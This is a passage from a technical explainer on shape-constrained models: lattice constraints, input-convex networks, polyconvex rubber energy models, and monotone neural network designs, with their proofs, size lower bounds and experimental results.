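$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_a}\;\ge\;\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_b}\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every } x.$$

On the small lattice, with $a$ as the first input, this adds two inequalities to those for monotonicity:

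$$f(0,1)\;\le\;\frac{f(0,0)+f(1,1)}{2}\;\le\;f(1,0).$$

The rule depends on units. One point of GPA and one point on the LSAT are not comparable, so the engineer has to choose how to scale one against the other. With calibrators, the curve for $a$ must also be at least as steep at its flattest point as the curve for $b$ is at its steepest, which practically rules out shapes such as logarithms. Range dominance is easier to use. It requires only that moving $a$ across its whole range changes the output at least as much as moving $b$ across its whole range, so the calibrators can still be curved.

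Gupta and colleagues tested both versions on weekly sales of 811 products. As they gave an unconstrained lattice more weeks of history, it fitted the training data better and the test data worse. Monotonicity reduced this overfitting, and requiring recent weeks to dominate older ones reduced it further.

According to TensorFlow's documentation, dominance constraints may not hold strictly when training ends, because the library's projection method stops after a set number of rounds. Anyone who relies on the guarantee should check the final values with the function the library provides.

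### A single peak

A function has a single peak if it never rises along any straight line leading away from its highest point. With one input, the grid values must rise up to the middle point and fall after it. The peak's position on the grid is fixed, but training an increasing calibrator can place the peak anywhere in the input's range.

With two inputs, the peak sits at the centre of a three-by-three grid. In one quarter of that grid, let $f(0,0)$ be the centre and $f(1,1)$ the corner. The 2020 paper required every step away from the centre to go down or stay level, so the corner could not be higher than either of its neighbours. Zhao and colleagues later showed that this was stricter than necessary. The exact conditions are

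$$f(1,0)\le f(0,0),\qquad f(0,1)\le f(0,0),\qquad f(1,1)\le\frac{f(1,0)+f(0,1)}{2}.$$

A centre of 1, neighbours of 0.8 and 0.2, and a corner of 0.4 satisfy these conditions, even though the value rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

Gupta and colleagues used the stricter version to predict climbers' daily success rate on Mount Rainier from 464 days of records. Requiring a single best combination of humidity and month cut the test error from 0.030 to 0.027, each with a margin of error just under 0.002. They chose this constraint after seeing a similar pattern in the data, so the gain is weaker evidence than if they had chosen it beforehand.

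### Input-convex neural networks

A convex function has no misleading low points. If no small change to the input lowers the output, the output is already at its minimum. Amos, Xu and Kolter (2016), in *Input Convex Neural Networks*, designed networks with this property so that a computer could efficiently search for the best input, such as the best action for a robot. Each layer computes

$$z_{k+1}=g\bigl(W_kz_k+U_kx+b_k\bigr),$$

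where $z_k$ is the output of the previous layer, $x$ is the original input and $g$ is the activation function. The network is convex in $x$ if the weights $W_k$ are non-negative and $g$ is convex and non-decreasing. The weights $U_k$, which connect the input directly to each layer, can have either sign, and so can the biases $b_k$.

The condition on $W_k$ is needed because a sum of convex functions is convex, but a negative weight turns a valley into a hill. The term $U_kx+b_k$ is linear, so it adds no curvature whatever its sign. For the activation, let $u(x)$ be the convex function that enters it. With one input, the chain rule gives

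$$\frac{d^2}{dx^2}\,g(u(x))=g''(u)\,(u')^2+g'(u)\,u''.$$

Since $u''$ and $(u')^2$ are never negative, the total can't be negative if $g''$ and $g'$ aren't. ReLU meets both conditions on $g$, since it is convex and non-decreasing. Neither condition is enough alone. Squaring is convex but decreases for negative numbers, and it turns the convex function $x^2-1$ into $(x^2-1)^2$, which has two valleys with a hump between them. Capping values at 1 is non-decreasing but not convex, and it turns $x^2$ into a valley that abruptly goes flat on both sides.

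Despite the restrictions, a large enough network of this kind can approximate any convex function as closely as desired, as *Fast and Reliable N-k Contingency Screening with Input-Convex Neural Networks* (2024) notes. Amos and colleagues also designed a version that is convex in some inputs and unrestricted in the others. Training is still a non-convex problem, because the convexity guarantee applies to the inputs and not the parameters.

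If the weights $U_k$ are also non-negative, the network is both convex and increasing. Gupta and colleagues extended the partially convex design this way in their 2018 paper, but they could not make the network increasing in an input without also making it convex or concave in that input, or make it convex in one input and concave in another. A lattice model allows any mixture of these constraints, as long as each constraint applies to a single input.

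### Adding more layers

Calibrators, which change a lattice's inputs, and later layers, which change its output, can break a shape constraint even if they are all increasing functions. For example, the sum $x_1+x_2$ equals 0, 1, 1 and 2 at the four corners of the unit square. Raising the first input adds 1 whether the second is low or high, so the Edgeworth constraint holds. If the next layer takes a square root, the values become 0, 1, 1 and 1.41. Raising the first input now adds 1 when the second is low but only 0.41 when it is high, so the constraint fails.

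The Edgeworth constraint compares the sizes of two differences, and applying an increasing function to the output can break it by stretching one difference more than the other. An increasing function can't change which of two outputs is larger, so it preserves monotonicity, the trapezoid constraint and the single peak, which depend only on that order. It also preserves monotonic dominance, because that constraint is equivalent to requiring that the output not fall when $a$ rises and $b$ drops by the same amount. The table gives conditions that guarantee each shape is preserved.

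| Shape | Increasing calibrators on the inputs | Increasing function on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone | Always | Always |
| Increasing and concave in one input | If that input's calibrator is concave | If the function is concave |
| Edgeworth | Always | If the function is convex and the model increases in both inputs |
| Trapezoid | If they cover the full range | Always |
| Monotonic dominance | If the dominant input's calibrator is always the steeper | Always |
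| Range dominance | If they cover the full range | If the function is a straight line |
| Single peak | Always with one input | Always |

With several inputs, the definition of a single peak uses straight lines, which calibrators can bend. The function still has only one highest point, which Zhao and colleagues find by inverting the calibrators. Ensembles add models together, which preserves every shape in the table except the single peak. Two models that peak in different places can add up to a function with two peaks, so the models in Zhao and colleagues' ensembles share one set of calibrators and one centre.

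A deep lattice network can preserve a trapezoid constraint through any number of increasing layers. An Edgeworth constraint is much harder to preserve because the later layers have to be convex and the model has to increase in both inputs. Cotter and colleagues consider it unreasonable to require the model to increase in the second input when that input measures precision. For example, a large number of reviews should not improve a restaurant's score if the reviews are bad.

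Trapezoid constraints are easier to preserve in deep models, but they may fit the data less well than Edgeworth constraints. Gupta and colleagues trained models on data from the United States to predict what users wanted from a search query, then tested them on other countries. Adding Edgeworth constraints to a monotone model changed the test error from 0.752 to 0.751, while adding trapezoid constraints raised it to 0.764. The researchers suggest that trapezoid constraints restrict the calibrators more.

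### Trained on family apps, tested on the rest

The Google papers argue that shape constraints are most useful when a model is applied to data unlike its training data. An experiment in the 2020 paper compared test data that resembled the training data with test data that didn't, using public records of 10,285 apps in Google's Play Store. A calibrated lattice predicted the logarithm of an app's number of installations from its number of reviews, average rating, price, download size and age rating.

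Gupta and colleagues first trained the lattice on apps in the "Family" category, 18% of the total, and tested it on all other categories. They then repeated the experiment with random splits, training on 80% of the apps and adding the category as a sixth input. The monotonicity constraints required predicted installations to rise with the number of reviews and the rating, and to fall with price. The Edgeworth constraint made reviews and rating complements. The dominance constraints made the number of reviews matter more than price, and price more than rating, in the range sense. The table shows the mean squared errors on test data.

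| Constraints | Other categories | Random split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.279 | 1.234 |
| Monotonicity | 1.276 | 1.236 |
| Monotonicity and Edgeworth | 1.279 | 1.229 |
| Monotonicity and dominance | 1.250 | 1.237 |
| All | 1.252 | 1.246 |

With random splits, the differences were within the margins of error of about 0.01. On the unfamiliar categories, dominance reduced the error by 2.3%, well outside the margin of about 0.003, while monotonicity alone made no clear difference. This supports the claim only weakly. The Family training set was less than a quarter the size of the other one, so the constraints may have helped because data were scarce rather than because the test apps were different. The margins also reflect only the variation from repeated training on a single split. Gupta and colleagues also tried several dominance constraints and reported the ones that worked best.

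In a less favourable case, Gupta and colleagues' 2018 paper predicted sales of jigsaw puzzles from reviews, using 156 training examples and 200 later test examples. Adding diminishing returns to a monotone lattice ensemble reduced the test error from 8,838 to 8,315, but an ordinary unconstrained neural network had an error of 5,652, lower than any constrained model. With so little data, that ranking could easily be luck, but the experiment does not show that a constrained model is the better choice when conditions change.

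### Rubber

In some physical problems, the shape constraint comes from theory. To simulate rubber, engineers need a function that gives the energy stored in it when it is stretched, and the slopes of that function give the forces. Engineers commonly require the energy to be polyconvex, which means that it is a jointly convex function of the matrix describing the deformation and of that matrix's cofactors and determinant, which are calculated from its entries. Polyconvexity implies ellipticity, a property that keeps simulations stable.

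Holthusen, Flaschel and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking data-driven material models on the classic Treloar dataset*, include an input-convex network built to meet this requirement. If $\lambda_1$, $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_3$ are the factors by which the rubber stretches in three perpendicular directions, the network's inputs are

$$I_1=\lambda_1^2+\lambda_2^2+\lambda_3^2,\qquad I_2=(\lambda_1\lambda_2)^2+(\lambda_1\lambda_3)^2+(\lambda_2\lambda_3)^2.$$

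$I_1$ is a convex function of the deformation matrix and $I_2$ is a convex function of its cofactors. By the chain rule argument, the energy is polyconvex if the network is convex and non-decreasing in $I_1$ and $I_2$. The weights $U_k$ therefore have to be non-negative as well as the $W_k$. Monotonicity also ensures that the energy is never negative if it is set to zero when the rubber is at rest, because both inputs equal 3 at that point and can't go lower if the rubber's volume stays constant.

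Holthusen and colleagues trained the network on 1944 measurements of rubber stretched either in one direction or equally in two. They tested it on a third kind of deformation, pure shear, where it explained 99.77% of the variation in the measured stress, but a four-parameter polynomial did just as well as the 371-parameter network. The benchmark also didn't include an unconstrained network, so it shows that the constraints allow a good fit but not that they improve it. Engineers have started to use such networks in larger simulations. *Implementation of Hyperelastic Physics-Augmented Neural Networks in the Explicit Finite Element Codes* (2026) adds one to the programs Simcenter Radioss and OpenRadioss and uses it to simulate impacts.

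Even here, physics does not fully determine which shape to build in. In *On limitations of polyconvexity*, Klein, Ortigosa and colleagues (2026) point out that polyconvexity has no direct physical meaning. Engineers use it because they have no practical way to build in ellipticity alone. Some stable materials are elliptic but not polyconvex, so a polyconvex model may fit them poorly. Other materials, such as damaged ones, can lose ellipticity altogether. Klein and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to keep the energy monotone in inputs such as $I_1$ and $I_2$ but drop convexity. This makes the model more flexible but removes the guarantee of stability.

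## How can non-negative weights make a neural network monotone without making it too simple?

The simplest way to make a neural network monotone is to forbid negative weights, an idea that *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* traces to a 1993 paper by Archer and Wang. Unlike a lattice, such a network doesn't need a table that doubles in size with each extra input. But with ReLU, the usual activation, the restriction also excludes many monotone functions, including any that level off. Researchers have found several ways to avoid this problem, and some of the resulting networks are much easier to train than others.

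### The proof, layer by layer

Let $h^{(0)}=x$ be the input and let each later layer compute

$$h^{(\ell+1)}=\sigma\bigl(W^{(\ell)}h^{(\ell)}+b^{(\ell)}\bigr).$$

A neural network is monotone if none of its weights is negative and its activation $\sigma$ never decreases. The biases can have any sign. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) proves this by induction for networks with one input, and the same proof works for several. Suppose two inputs satisfy $x\le x'$ in every component. Multiplying by non-negative weights and adding up the results preserves the inequality, and so does adding the same bias to both sides or applying $\sigma$. The inequality therefore holds for the outputs of the first layer and, by the same argument, for each later layer up to the final output.

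Only the first layer needs to know which way each input should act. Runje and Shankaranarayana (2023), in *Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, give each input a label $t_i$, which is 1 for increasing, −1 for decreasing and 0 for unconstrained. The first layer then uses $|w|$, $-|w|$ or $w$ as the weight on that input, and all later weights are non-negative. In a lender's model, a first-layer unit might compute

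$$\sigma(0.6\cdot\text{income}-0.8\cdot\text{debt}+w\cdot\text{years at address}+b),$$

where $w$ can have either sign. When debt rises, no first-layer unit rises, so the score can't rise either. The proof compares two applicants with the same number of years at their address, so the sign of $w$ doesn't matter.

Complicated unconstrained inputs, such as images, can also pass through a separate ordinary network whose outputs join the monotone part at a later layer. *Smooth Min-Max Monotonic Networks* (Igel, 2024) describes a more flexible option: a subnetwork with non-negative outputs uses the unconstrained inputs to set the weights on the constrained ones. The effect of income could then vary with years at an address without changing direction.

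### Why ReLU makes the network convex

A ReLU network without negative weights is convex in its inputs, for the same reason that input-convex networks are. Its output can get steeper as an input rises, but it can never level off.

The function $f(x)=\min(x,1)$ on the interval from 0 to 2 shows how much this matters. It rises to 1 and then stays flat. Suppose a convex function $N$ were less than 0.25 away from it everywhere. Then $N(0)<0.25$ and $N(2)<1.25$, and convexity would give

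$$N(1)\;\le\;\frac{N(0)+N(2)}{2}\;<\;0.75.$$

But $f(1)=1$, so $N(1)$ would have to be greater than 0.75. Every such network, whatever its size, therefore has an error of at least 0.25 somewhere. The straight line $0.25+0.5x$ has a maximum error of exactly 0.25, so a network with a single unit already does as well as possible. *Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (Mikulincer and Reichman, 2022) gives the example of $\sqrt{x}$ between 0 and 1, where the error must reach at least 1/8.

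With several inputs, ReLU networks with non-negative weights can't even represent every function that is both convex and monotone. Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* that such networks can't approximate $\max(x_1,x_2)$. Every such network satisfies the Edgeworth constraint, which this function violates. Under the constraint, raising one input increases the output at least as much when the other input is high as when it is low. Weighted sums satisfy the constraint, and convex increasing activations preserve it.

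Raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 increases $\max(x_1, x_2)$ by 1 when $x_2=0$ and by nothing when $x_2=1$. Such a network can't reproduce this drop, because raising one of its inputs never reduces the effect of raising another. Its errors at the four corners of the square must add up to at least 1, so it is off by at least 0.25 at one of them. In economic terms, the network treats all its inputs as complements and can't represent substitutes.

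### Taking the minimum of several maxima

The first repair dates from 1997, when Sill, in *Monotonic Networks*, arranged linear units into groups and computed

$$y(x)=\min_k\;\max_j\;\bigl(w^{(k,j)}\cdot x+b^{(k,j)}\bigr).$$

The network is monotone because its weights are non-negative and neither the maximum nor the minimum can fall when its inputs rise. The maximum within each group produces convex shapes, and the minimum over groups allows the function to level off. Two groups of one unit each are enough for the worked example. One outputs $x$ and the other outputs 1, so the network outputs exactly $\min(x,1)$.

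Sill proved that these networks can approximate any monotone function with bounded slopes on a unit cube. The proof places a grid over the cube and assigns a group to each grid point $s$. That group outputs $f(s)$ wherever every input is at or below its value at $s$, and rises steeply once any input goes above it. At any point $x$, the smallest output over all groups lies between the values of $f$ at the grid points just below and just above $x$, and a finer grid brings those two values closer together. The number of groups in this construction grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so the proof doesn't show that a network of practical size will fit well.

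Sill also tested the method on 196 corporate bond ratings with 10 financial ratios as inputs. The best min-max network had an average test error of 3.43, against 3.77 for the best ordinary network and 4.09 for a linear model. This is weaker evidence for using prior knowledge than it seems, because Sill took the direction of each constraint from a linear model fitted to the training data. The firm that supplied the data did not reveal what the ratios were.

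Min-max networks are hard to train because a single linear unit determines the output at any given input, and the gradient for every other unit is zero. If a unit doesn't determine the output for any training example, there is no gradient to adjust it. Igel trained networks with 36 units on three simple curves, 21 times each. On average, only 3.7 units determined the output at any of the test points before training, and only 2.8 did afterward, so a typical trained network approximated the curve with about three straight pieces.

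Igel's solution is to replace the maximum with a smooth function,

$$\mathrm{LSE}_\beta(a_1,\dots,a_n)=\frac1\beta\ln\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\beta a_i},$$

which exceeds the true maximum by at most $\ln(n)/\beta$. Using $-\beta$ instead gives a smooth minimum, with the same limit on the error in the other direction. The slope of either function is a weighted average of the slopes of its inputs, with every weight positive. The network therefore stays monotone, and every unit receives some of the gradient. In the worked example, the smooth minimum of $x$ and 1 is furthest off at $x=1$, by $\ln(2)/\beta$, or about 0.07 when $\beta=10$. Training adjusts $\beta$ along with the weights.

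In Igel's experiments, on average more than 31 of the 36 units still had a non-zero gradient after training, and the median test error was at most about a tenth of the original network's. All three curves were smooth, which favours a smooth model.

Smoothing makes the network harder to invert. With true maxima and minima, a formula gives the value of one input at which the output reaches a chosen level. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) uses the smooth version and has to search for that value numerically. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) instead smooths the maxima and minima with power means. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) keeps the true maxima and minima but passes each group's maximum through a small monotone network before taking the minimum.

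### Steps, and how many layers they need

An activation that levels off at both ends also avoids convexity. The sigmoid, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, rises from 0 to 1 in an S shape, and large weights make it almost a sudden step. With one input, a sum of steps with positive heights makes a rising staircase. For $x \ge 0$, the sum of ten steps of height 0.1, placed at 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, stays within 0.05 of $\min(x,1)$.

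Daniels and Velikova (2010), in *Monotone and partially monotone neural networks*, proved that such a network with $k$ inputs needs at most $k$ hidden layers (those before the final weighted sum) to approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded domain. Minin, van Bruggen and Daniels (2010), in *Comparison of universal approximators incorporating partial monotonicity by structure*, showed that both layered monotone networks and min-max networks can also approximate partially monotone functions.

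One hidden layer is not enough for two inputs, and four points suffice to prove it. Suppose the output should be 1 at (1,1) and 0 at (0,0), (2,0) and (0,2). This is consistent with monotonicity, because the componentwise order does not rank (1,1) against (2,0) or (0,2). A step unit switches on when $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ reaches some threshold. If it is on at (1,1), it must also be on at (2,0) or (0,2), because twice the larger weight is at least the sum of both. If it is on at (0,0), it is on at all four points. Adding up the units, with non-negative output weights, gives

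$$N(2,0)+N(0,2)\;\ge\;N(1,1)+N(0,0),$$

but the target values would require $0\ge1$. The argument is adapted from Mikulincer and Reichman, who omit (0,0). Without that point, a network with an output bias of −1 can fit the other three.

Mikulincer and Reichman also proved that three hidden layers of step units are enough for any number of inputs. They sort the training points by their known values, $0\le y_1\le y_2\le\dots\le y_n$, and build the network as follows.

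1. The first layer compares the new input with every training point, one coordinate at a time.
2. In the second layer, unit $i$ switches on if the new input is at least training point $i$ in every coordinate.
3. In the third layer, unit $i$ switches on if any second-layer unit from $i$ onwards is on.
4. The output adds $y_i-y_{i-1}$ for every third-layer unit that is on, with $y_0=0$.

The sum is the largest known value among the training points at or below the new input. No weight is negative, because the values are in increasing order. If the training points form a fine grid, the result approximates any continuous monotone function. The construction requires training values that are already monotone, so it doesn't show how to fit noisy data.

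Step units also can't be trained with gradient-based methods, because their slope is zero everywhere except at the jump. Sigmoid units can be trained, but learning is slow wherever they are nearly flat. Because sigmoids are bounded, the network's output is bounded too, so it can't continue a rising trend indefinitely beyond the range of the training data.

### Reflecting the activation

A simple change lets networks keep ReLU. Rotating its graph by half a turn about the origin gives

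$$-\mathrm{ReLU}(-z)=\min(z,0),$$

which is also non-decreasing but is concave. One unit with this activation represents the worked example exactly:

$$1+\min(x-1,0).$$

When $x$ is below 1, $1+\min(0,\,x-1)$ equals $1+(x-1)=x$. When $x$ is above 1, the minimum is zero and the output stays at 1. Both weights equal 1, and the only negative number, $-1$, is a bias.

Runje and Shankaranarayana divide the units in each layer among three activations: the original, its reflection, and a bounded function that joins parts of the two. For ReLU, the bounded function clips values to the range from −1 to 1. The designer chooses how many units get each activation. A network that uses only ReLU is convex, and one that uses only its reflection is concave.

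The bounded function lets a single hidden layer produce a curve that is flat, then rises, then is flat again. ReLU and reflected units alone can't do this, because with positive weights every ReLU unit slopes upwards at the far right and every reflected unit slopes upwards at the far left. The proof that Runje and Shankaranarayana's networks can approximate any continuous monotone function uses only bounded units and relies on Daniels and Velikova's theorem, so it requires up to $k$ layers for $k$ inputs. The proof doesn't explain why the best networks in their experiments worked, since those were much shallower and had mostly unbounded units.

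Two layers remove the need for a bounded activation. The function

$$1+\min(\mathrm{ReLU}(x)-1,\,0)$$

is 0 for negative $x$, rises with $x$ up to 1, and stays there. Multiplying $x$ by a large number turns it into nearly a step. Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, developed this observation into a general theorem. An activation saturates on a side if it levels off there, so ReLU saturates on the left and its reflection on the right. Sartor and colleagues proved that a network with non-negative weights and three hidden layers can fit any monotone data set if its activations are non-decreasing and saturate on alternating sides. Such networks can therefore approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded domain, whatever the number of inputs.

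This is as many layers as Mikulincer and Reichman needed with steps. Replacing each step with two ReLU layers would have taken six. The proof builds the function in a similar way. The first layer divides the space along planes, the second and third combine the regions into sets where the function is at least a given value, and the output adds up the increases. The proof also shows that Runje and Shankaranarayana's third activation is unnecessary in a deep enough network.

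If two consecutive layers have only non-positive weights, with ReLU between them, the two changes of sign cancel, and the result is equivalent to using non-negative weights with a reflected ReLU. The worked example becomes $1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, with both weights equal to −1. The theorem therefore implies that a four-layer ReLU network with only non-positive weights can approximate any continuous monotone function, whereas one with only non-negative weights can represent only convex functions. Sartor and colleagues leave open whether a similar result holds for activations that never level off, such as leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope for negative inputs.

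### Keeping the weights non-negative in training

Training can push any weight below zero, so deep lattice networks set negative weights to zero after each step. A common alternative is to calculate each weight $w$ from an unrestricted number $u$, using a function that is never negative, and train $u$ instead. Sartor and colleagues name the absolute value and the square as typical choices, while Sill used the exponential. Another option is softplus, $\ln(1+e^u)$, a smooth version of ReLU that is always positive.

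These choices affect how fast a weight can change. By the chain rule, a small gradient step on $u$ changes $w$ by $(dw/du)^2$ times as much as a step on $w$ with the same learning rate. The table gives this factor for a large and a small weight.

| Weight | Factor at $w=1$ | Factor at $w=0.01$ | Can the weight be exactly zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\lvert u\rvert$ | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| $u^2$ | 4 | 0.04 | Yes, but the gradient there is zero |
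| $e^u$ | 1 | 0.0001 | No |
| $\ln(1+e^u)$ | 0.40 | 0.0001 | No |

With the exponential or softplus, a weight that has become very small barely changes, so a unit that gives an input almost no weight early in training may be slow to start using it. The absolute value avoids this, but if a step moves $u$ past zero, the weight starts to grow again. The figures apply to plain gradient descent and change with optimisers that rescale each step, such as Adam.

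Starting values are a bigger problem. Ordinary networks begin with random weights centred on zero, so the contributions to each unit largely cancel. Non-negative weights can't cancel. If 128 sigmoid units each output 0.5 and the weights average 0.05, the next unit receives 3.2. The sigmoid's slope there is about 0.04, compared with 0.25 at its centre, and the gradient shrinks again with every such layer. With ReLU, the sums grow from layer to layer instead, and the gradient grows with them. Sartor and colleagues measured the average size of the gradient in networks with 128 units per layer, over 20 random starts:

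| Network | 4 layers | 10 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | 0.0019 | 0.00099 |
| Non-negative weights, ReLU | 3.54 | 3,311 |
| Activation switch | 0.010 | 1.259 |

Networks with non-positive weights can fail in a different way. If the inputs are non-negative and the biases start at zero, every ReLU in the first layer outputs zero and that layer's weights receive no gradient.

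The activation switch in the last row is Sartor and colleagues' solution. Each layer computes

$$\hat y=W^{+}\sigma(x)+W^{-}\sigma(-x)+b,$$

where $W^{+}$ contains the positive weights and $W^{-}$ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. A positive weight multiplies $\sigma(x)$, which never falls as $x$ rises. A negative weight multiplies $\sigma(-x)$, which never rises, so the product never falls either. The sign of a weight no longer sets the direction of an effect. It chooses between the activation and its reflection, and training can change that choice. The weights need no constraint, and Sartor and colleagues trained these networks from the standard starting values. The gradient still grows more than a hundredfold between 4 and 10 layers, so very deep versions might need more care.

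### How much larger a monotone network has to be

The approximation theorems show that monotone networks can approximate any continuous monotone function as closely as desired, but they may need far more units than unconstrained networks. Some of these extra units are needed even with one input. Suppose $n$ training points lie in increasing order and all have different values. As the input rises, step units with non-negative weights can switch on but never off, so each new value needs at least one more unit to switch on. Mikulincer and Reichman conclude that the first layer needs about $n$ units. Unconstrained networks can fit $n$ well-separated points with a number of units that grows only like $\sqrt n$.

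The gap can be much larger. Mikulincer and Reichman also constructed a monotone function of $d$ inputs that unconstrained step networks can approximate using a number of units polynomial in $d$, but any monotone step network that stays within 0.5 of the function everywhere needs at least $e^{d^\alpha}$ units, for some fixed $\alpha>0$.

The function comes from the theory of logical circuits. Its inputs describe which pairs of points in a graph are connected, and its value never falls when a connection is added. Éva Tardos had shown that circuits with AND, OR and NOT gates can compute it efficiently, but that circuits without NOT gates need exponentially many gates. Mikulincer and Reichman extended the function to inputs between 0 and 1 by treating each input as the probability of a connection and taking the function's average value. They then showed that a small monotone network for this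 extended function could be converted into a small circuit without NOT gates, which Tardos's result rules out. Negative weights can therefore make a network much smaller even when the function it computes is monotone.

Later work found similar costs for other activations. Bakaev and colleagues studied functions defined by $m_0=0$ and

$$m_n(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(x_n+m_{n-1}(x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})\bigr).$$

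A ReLU network with non-negative weights needs exactly $n$ hidden layers to represent $m_n$. An unconstrained ReLU network needs only two, because that is enough to represent any continuous function made of finitely many linear pieces. A shallower monotone network might still approximate $m_n$ closely, since this result concerns only exact representation.

*Neural Networks and (Virtual) Extended Formulations* (2024) proves exponential lower bounds on the size of monotone networks of maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums. The proof relates a network's size to the number of inequalities needed to describe a geometric shape. The paper also shows that allowing negative weights on the original inputs, as input-convex networks do, saves no units when the function is monotone.

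These lower bounds all concern specially constructed functions, and none shows that a credit score or a price forecast needs an enormous network. Mikulincer and Reichman's exponential gap also applies only to networks with step units, and only when error is measured as the largest error anywhere in the domain. They expect that extending it to sigmoids would take new ideas, and they leave open whether a similar gap exists for average squared error, which is closer to what training usually minimises.

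## Which constructions leave the weights free?

Networks with non-negative weights are awkward to initialise and train. Sartor and colleagues' activation switch is one way to let weights take either sign. Other designs instead restrict the sign of a network's output, the total size of its weights, the leaves of a decision tree or the coefficients of a curve. Each design has a short proof of monotonicity, but some of the guarantees hold only approximately in computer arithmetic.

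### Integrating a positive function

A function rises wherever its slope is positive. Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, use a neural network $g$ for the slope and recover the function by integration:

$$f(x)=b+\int_0^x g(t)\,dt,\qquad g(t)>0.$$

The function is monotone because its slope at $x$ is $g(x)$, the output of a network that is always positive. The network's last activation ensures this by returning $z+1$ for positive $z$ and $e^z$ otherwise. The rest of the network is unconstrained, including the signs of its weights.

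Any smooth increasing function is the integral of its slope, and a large enough network $g$ can approximate that slope. To approximate $\min(x,1)$, for example, $g$ has to be close to 1 up to $x=1$ and close to 0 after that. Because $g$ can never be exactly 0, its integral keeps rising slightly where $\min(x,1)$ is flat.

Unconstrained inputs can enter both $g$ and $b$ without affecting the proof. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks* (2021) uses this to model the probability distribution of an agent's future rewards. A second constrained input is harder to add. If $g(t,x_2)=e^{-x_2}$, which is always positive, the integral is $x_1e^{-x_2}$, which falls as $x_2$ rises when $x_1$ is positive. Each constrained input can have its own integral, but the inputs can't interact if we only add the integrals. To let them interact, we would have to feed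 the integrals into another monotone model.

The integral of a neural network rarely has a convenient formula, so Wehenkel and Louppe approximate it with Clenshaw–Curtis quadrature, a weighted sum of $g$ at a set of points between 0 and $x$. They used 20 to 100 points in most of their training runs and 100 in testing. A computer with enough memory can evaluate the points in parallel. Training doesn't have to store every step, because the gradient of the integral is the integral of the gradient, which can be computed as a running sum.

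The approximation weakens the guarantee. When $x$ changes, all the points move, and the sum can fall even though $g$ is positive everywhere. With three points, the rule is

$$\hat f(x)=b+\frac{x}{6}\left[g(0)+4\,g(x/2)+g(x)\right].$$

Suppose $b=0$ and $g$ is 0.1 everywhere except for a narrow spike between 0.45 and 0.55 that reaches 1 at 0.5. At $x=1$ the middle point is at the top of the spike, and the computed value is $(0.1+4+0.1)/6=0.7$. At $x=1.2$ the middle point is at 0.6, outside the spike, and the computed value falls to $1.2\times(0.1+0.4+0.1)/6=0.12$, although the true integral rises from 0.145 to 0.165.

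With 100 points, a spike has to be much narrower to cause trouble. Wehenkel and Louppe reduce the risk further by limiting how fast $g$ can change, and they observed that fewer than 100 points were then enough for the integral to converge. Their observation is evidence about their own networks, but it doesn't prove the result for every setting of the weights. One way to restore the proof is to join the values of $g$ at fixed points with straight lines and integrate those lines exactly. The result may be slightly inaccurate, but it can't fall. *Fixed Integral Neural Networks* (2023) avoids quadrature by using a network whose integral has an exact formula, and includes a way to keep the integrand positive.

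Wehenkel and Louppe designed their network for normalizing flows, which model a probability distribution by transforming it into simple noise with an invertible function. A strictly increasing function is invertible, and the calculation also uses its slope, which here is $g(x)$. Their flow did better than the other monotone flows on four of six data sets. They left a comparison with other monotone prediction models to future work, so a lender can't use these results to choose between an integral and a lattice.

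### Adding a line to a function with limited slope

If a function never falls faster than some rate $\lambda$, adding a line that rises at that rate makes it monotone. Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, compute

$$f(x)=g(x)+\lambda\sum_{i\in S}x_i,\qquad \left|\frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i}\right|\le\lambda,$$

where $S$ is the set of constrained inputs. The slope of $f$ in each of them is at least $-\lambda+\lambda=0$. The same three researchers had introduced the design in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks* (2021), and the LHCb experiment at CERN uses it to select particle collisions.

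The limit on $g$ is a Lipschitz bound, which caps how fast the output can change as the input changes. To enforce it, Nolte and colleagues normalise the weights of each layer, unlike layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs. For each unit, the software adds up the absolute values of the weights on its outgoing connections. If the sum is above a set limit, it divides those weights by the same factor to bring the sum down to the limit. With a limit of 1, for example, outgoing weights of 0.9 and −0.6 have absolute values that add up to 1.5, so they become 0.6 and −0.4.

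If one input then changes by $\delta$, the changes in the next layer add up to at most the limit times $\delta$. Activations with slopes no steeper than 1 can't enlarge the total. After $D$ layers, the output changes by at most the product of the $D$ limits times $\delta$, so setting each limit to $\lambda^{1/D}$ gives the required bound. Training adjusts the unnormalised weights, which can take any value.

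The bound applies to each input separately, so it allows $f$ to be flat in two inputs at once, which requires both slopes of $g$ to be $-\lambda$. A more common bound limits the Euclidean length of the gradient of $g$ to $\lambda$. It would exclude this case, because the two slopes together have length $\sqrt2\,\lambda$.

A Lipschitz bound also limits the effect of noise. The slope of $f$ lies between 0 and $2\lambda$ in a constrained input and between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$ in any other. If $\lambda=1$ and a measurement of a constrained input is off by 0.01, the output is off by at most 0.02. But the bound rules out steep functions. A score that climbs from 0 to 1 while a constrained input moves by 0.1 needs a slope of 10 somewhere, so $\lambda$ must be at least 5. Raising $\lambda$ to 5 also lets the model magnify errors in that input up to tenfold. Researchers have put similar bounds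 on transformers, the networks behind language models.

ReLU doesn't work well here. To represent $\min(x,1)$ with the smallest possible $\lambda$, 0.5, we need

$$g(x)=0.5-0.5\,|x-1|,$$

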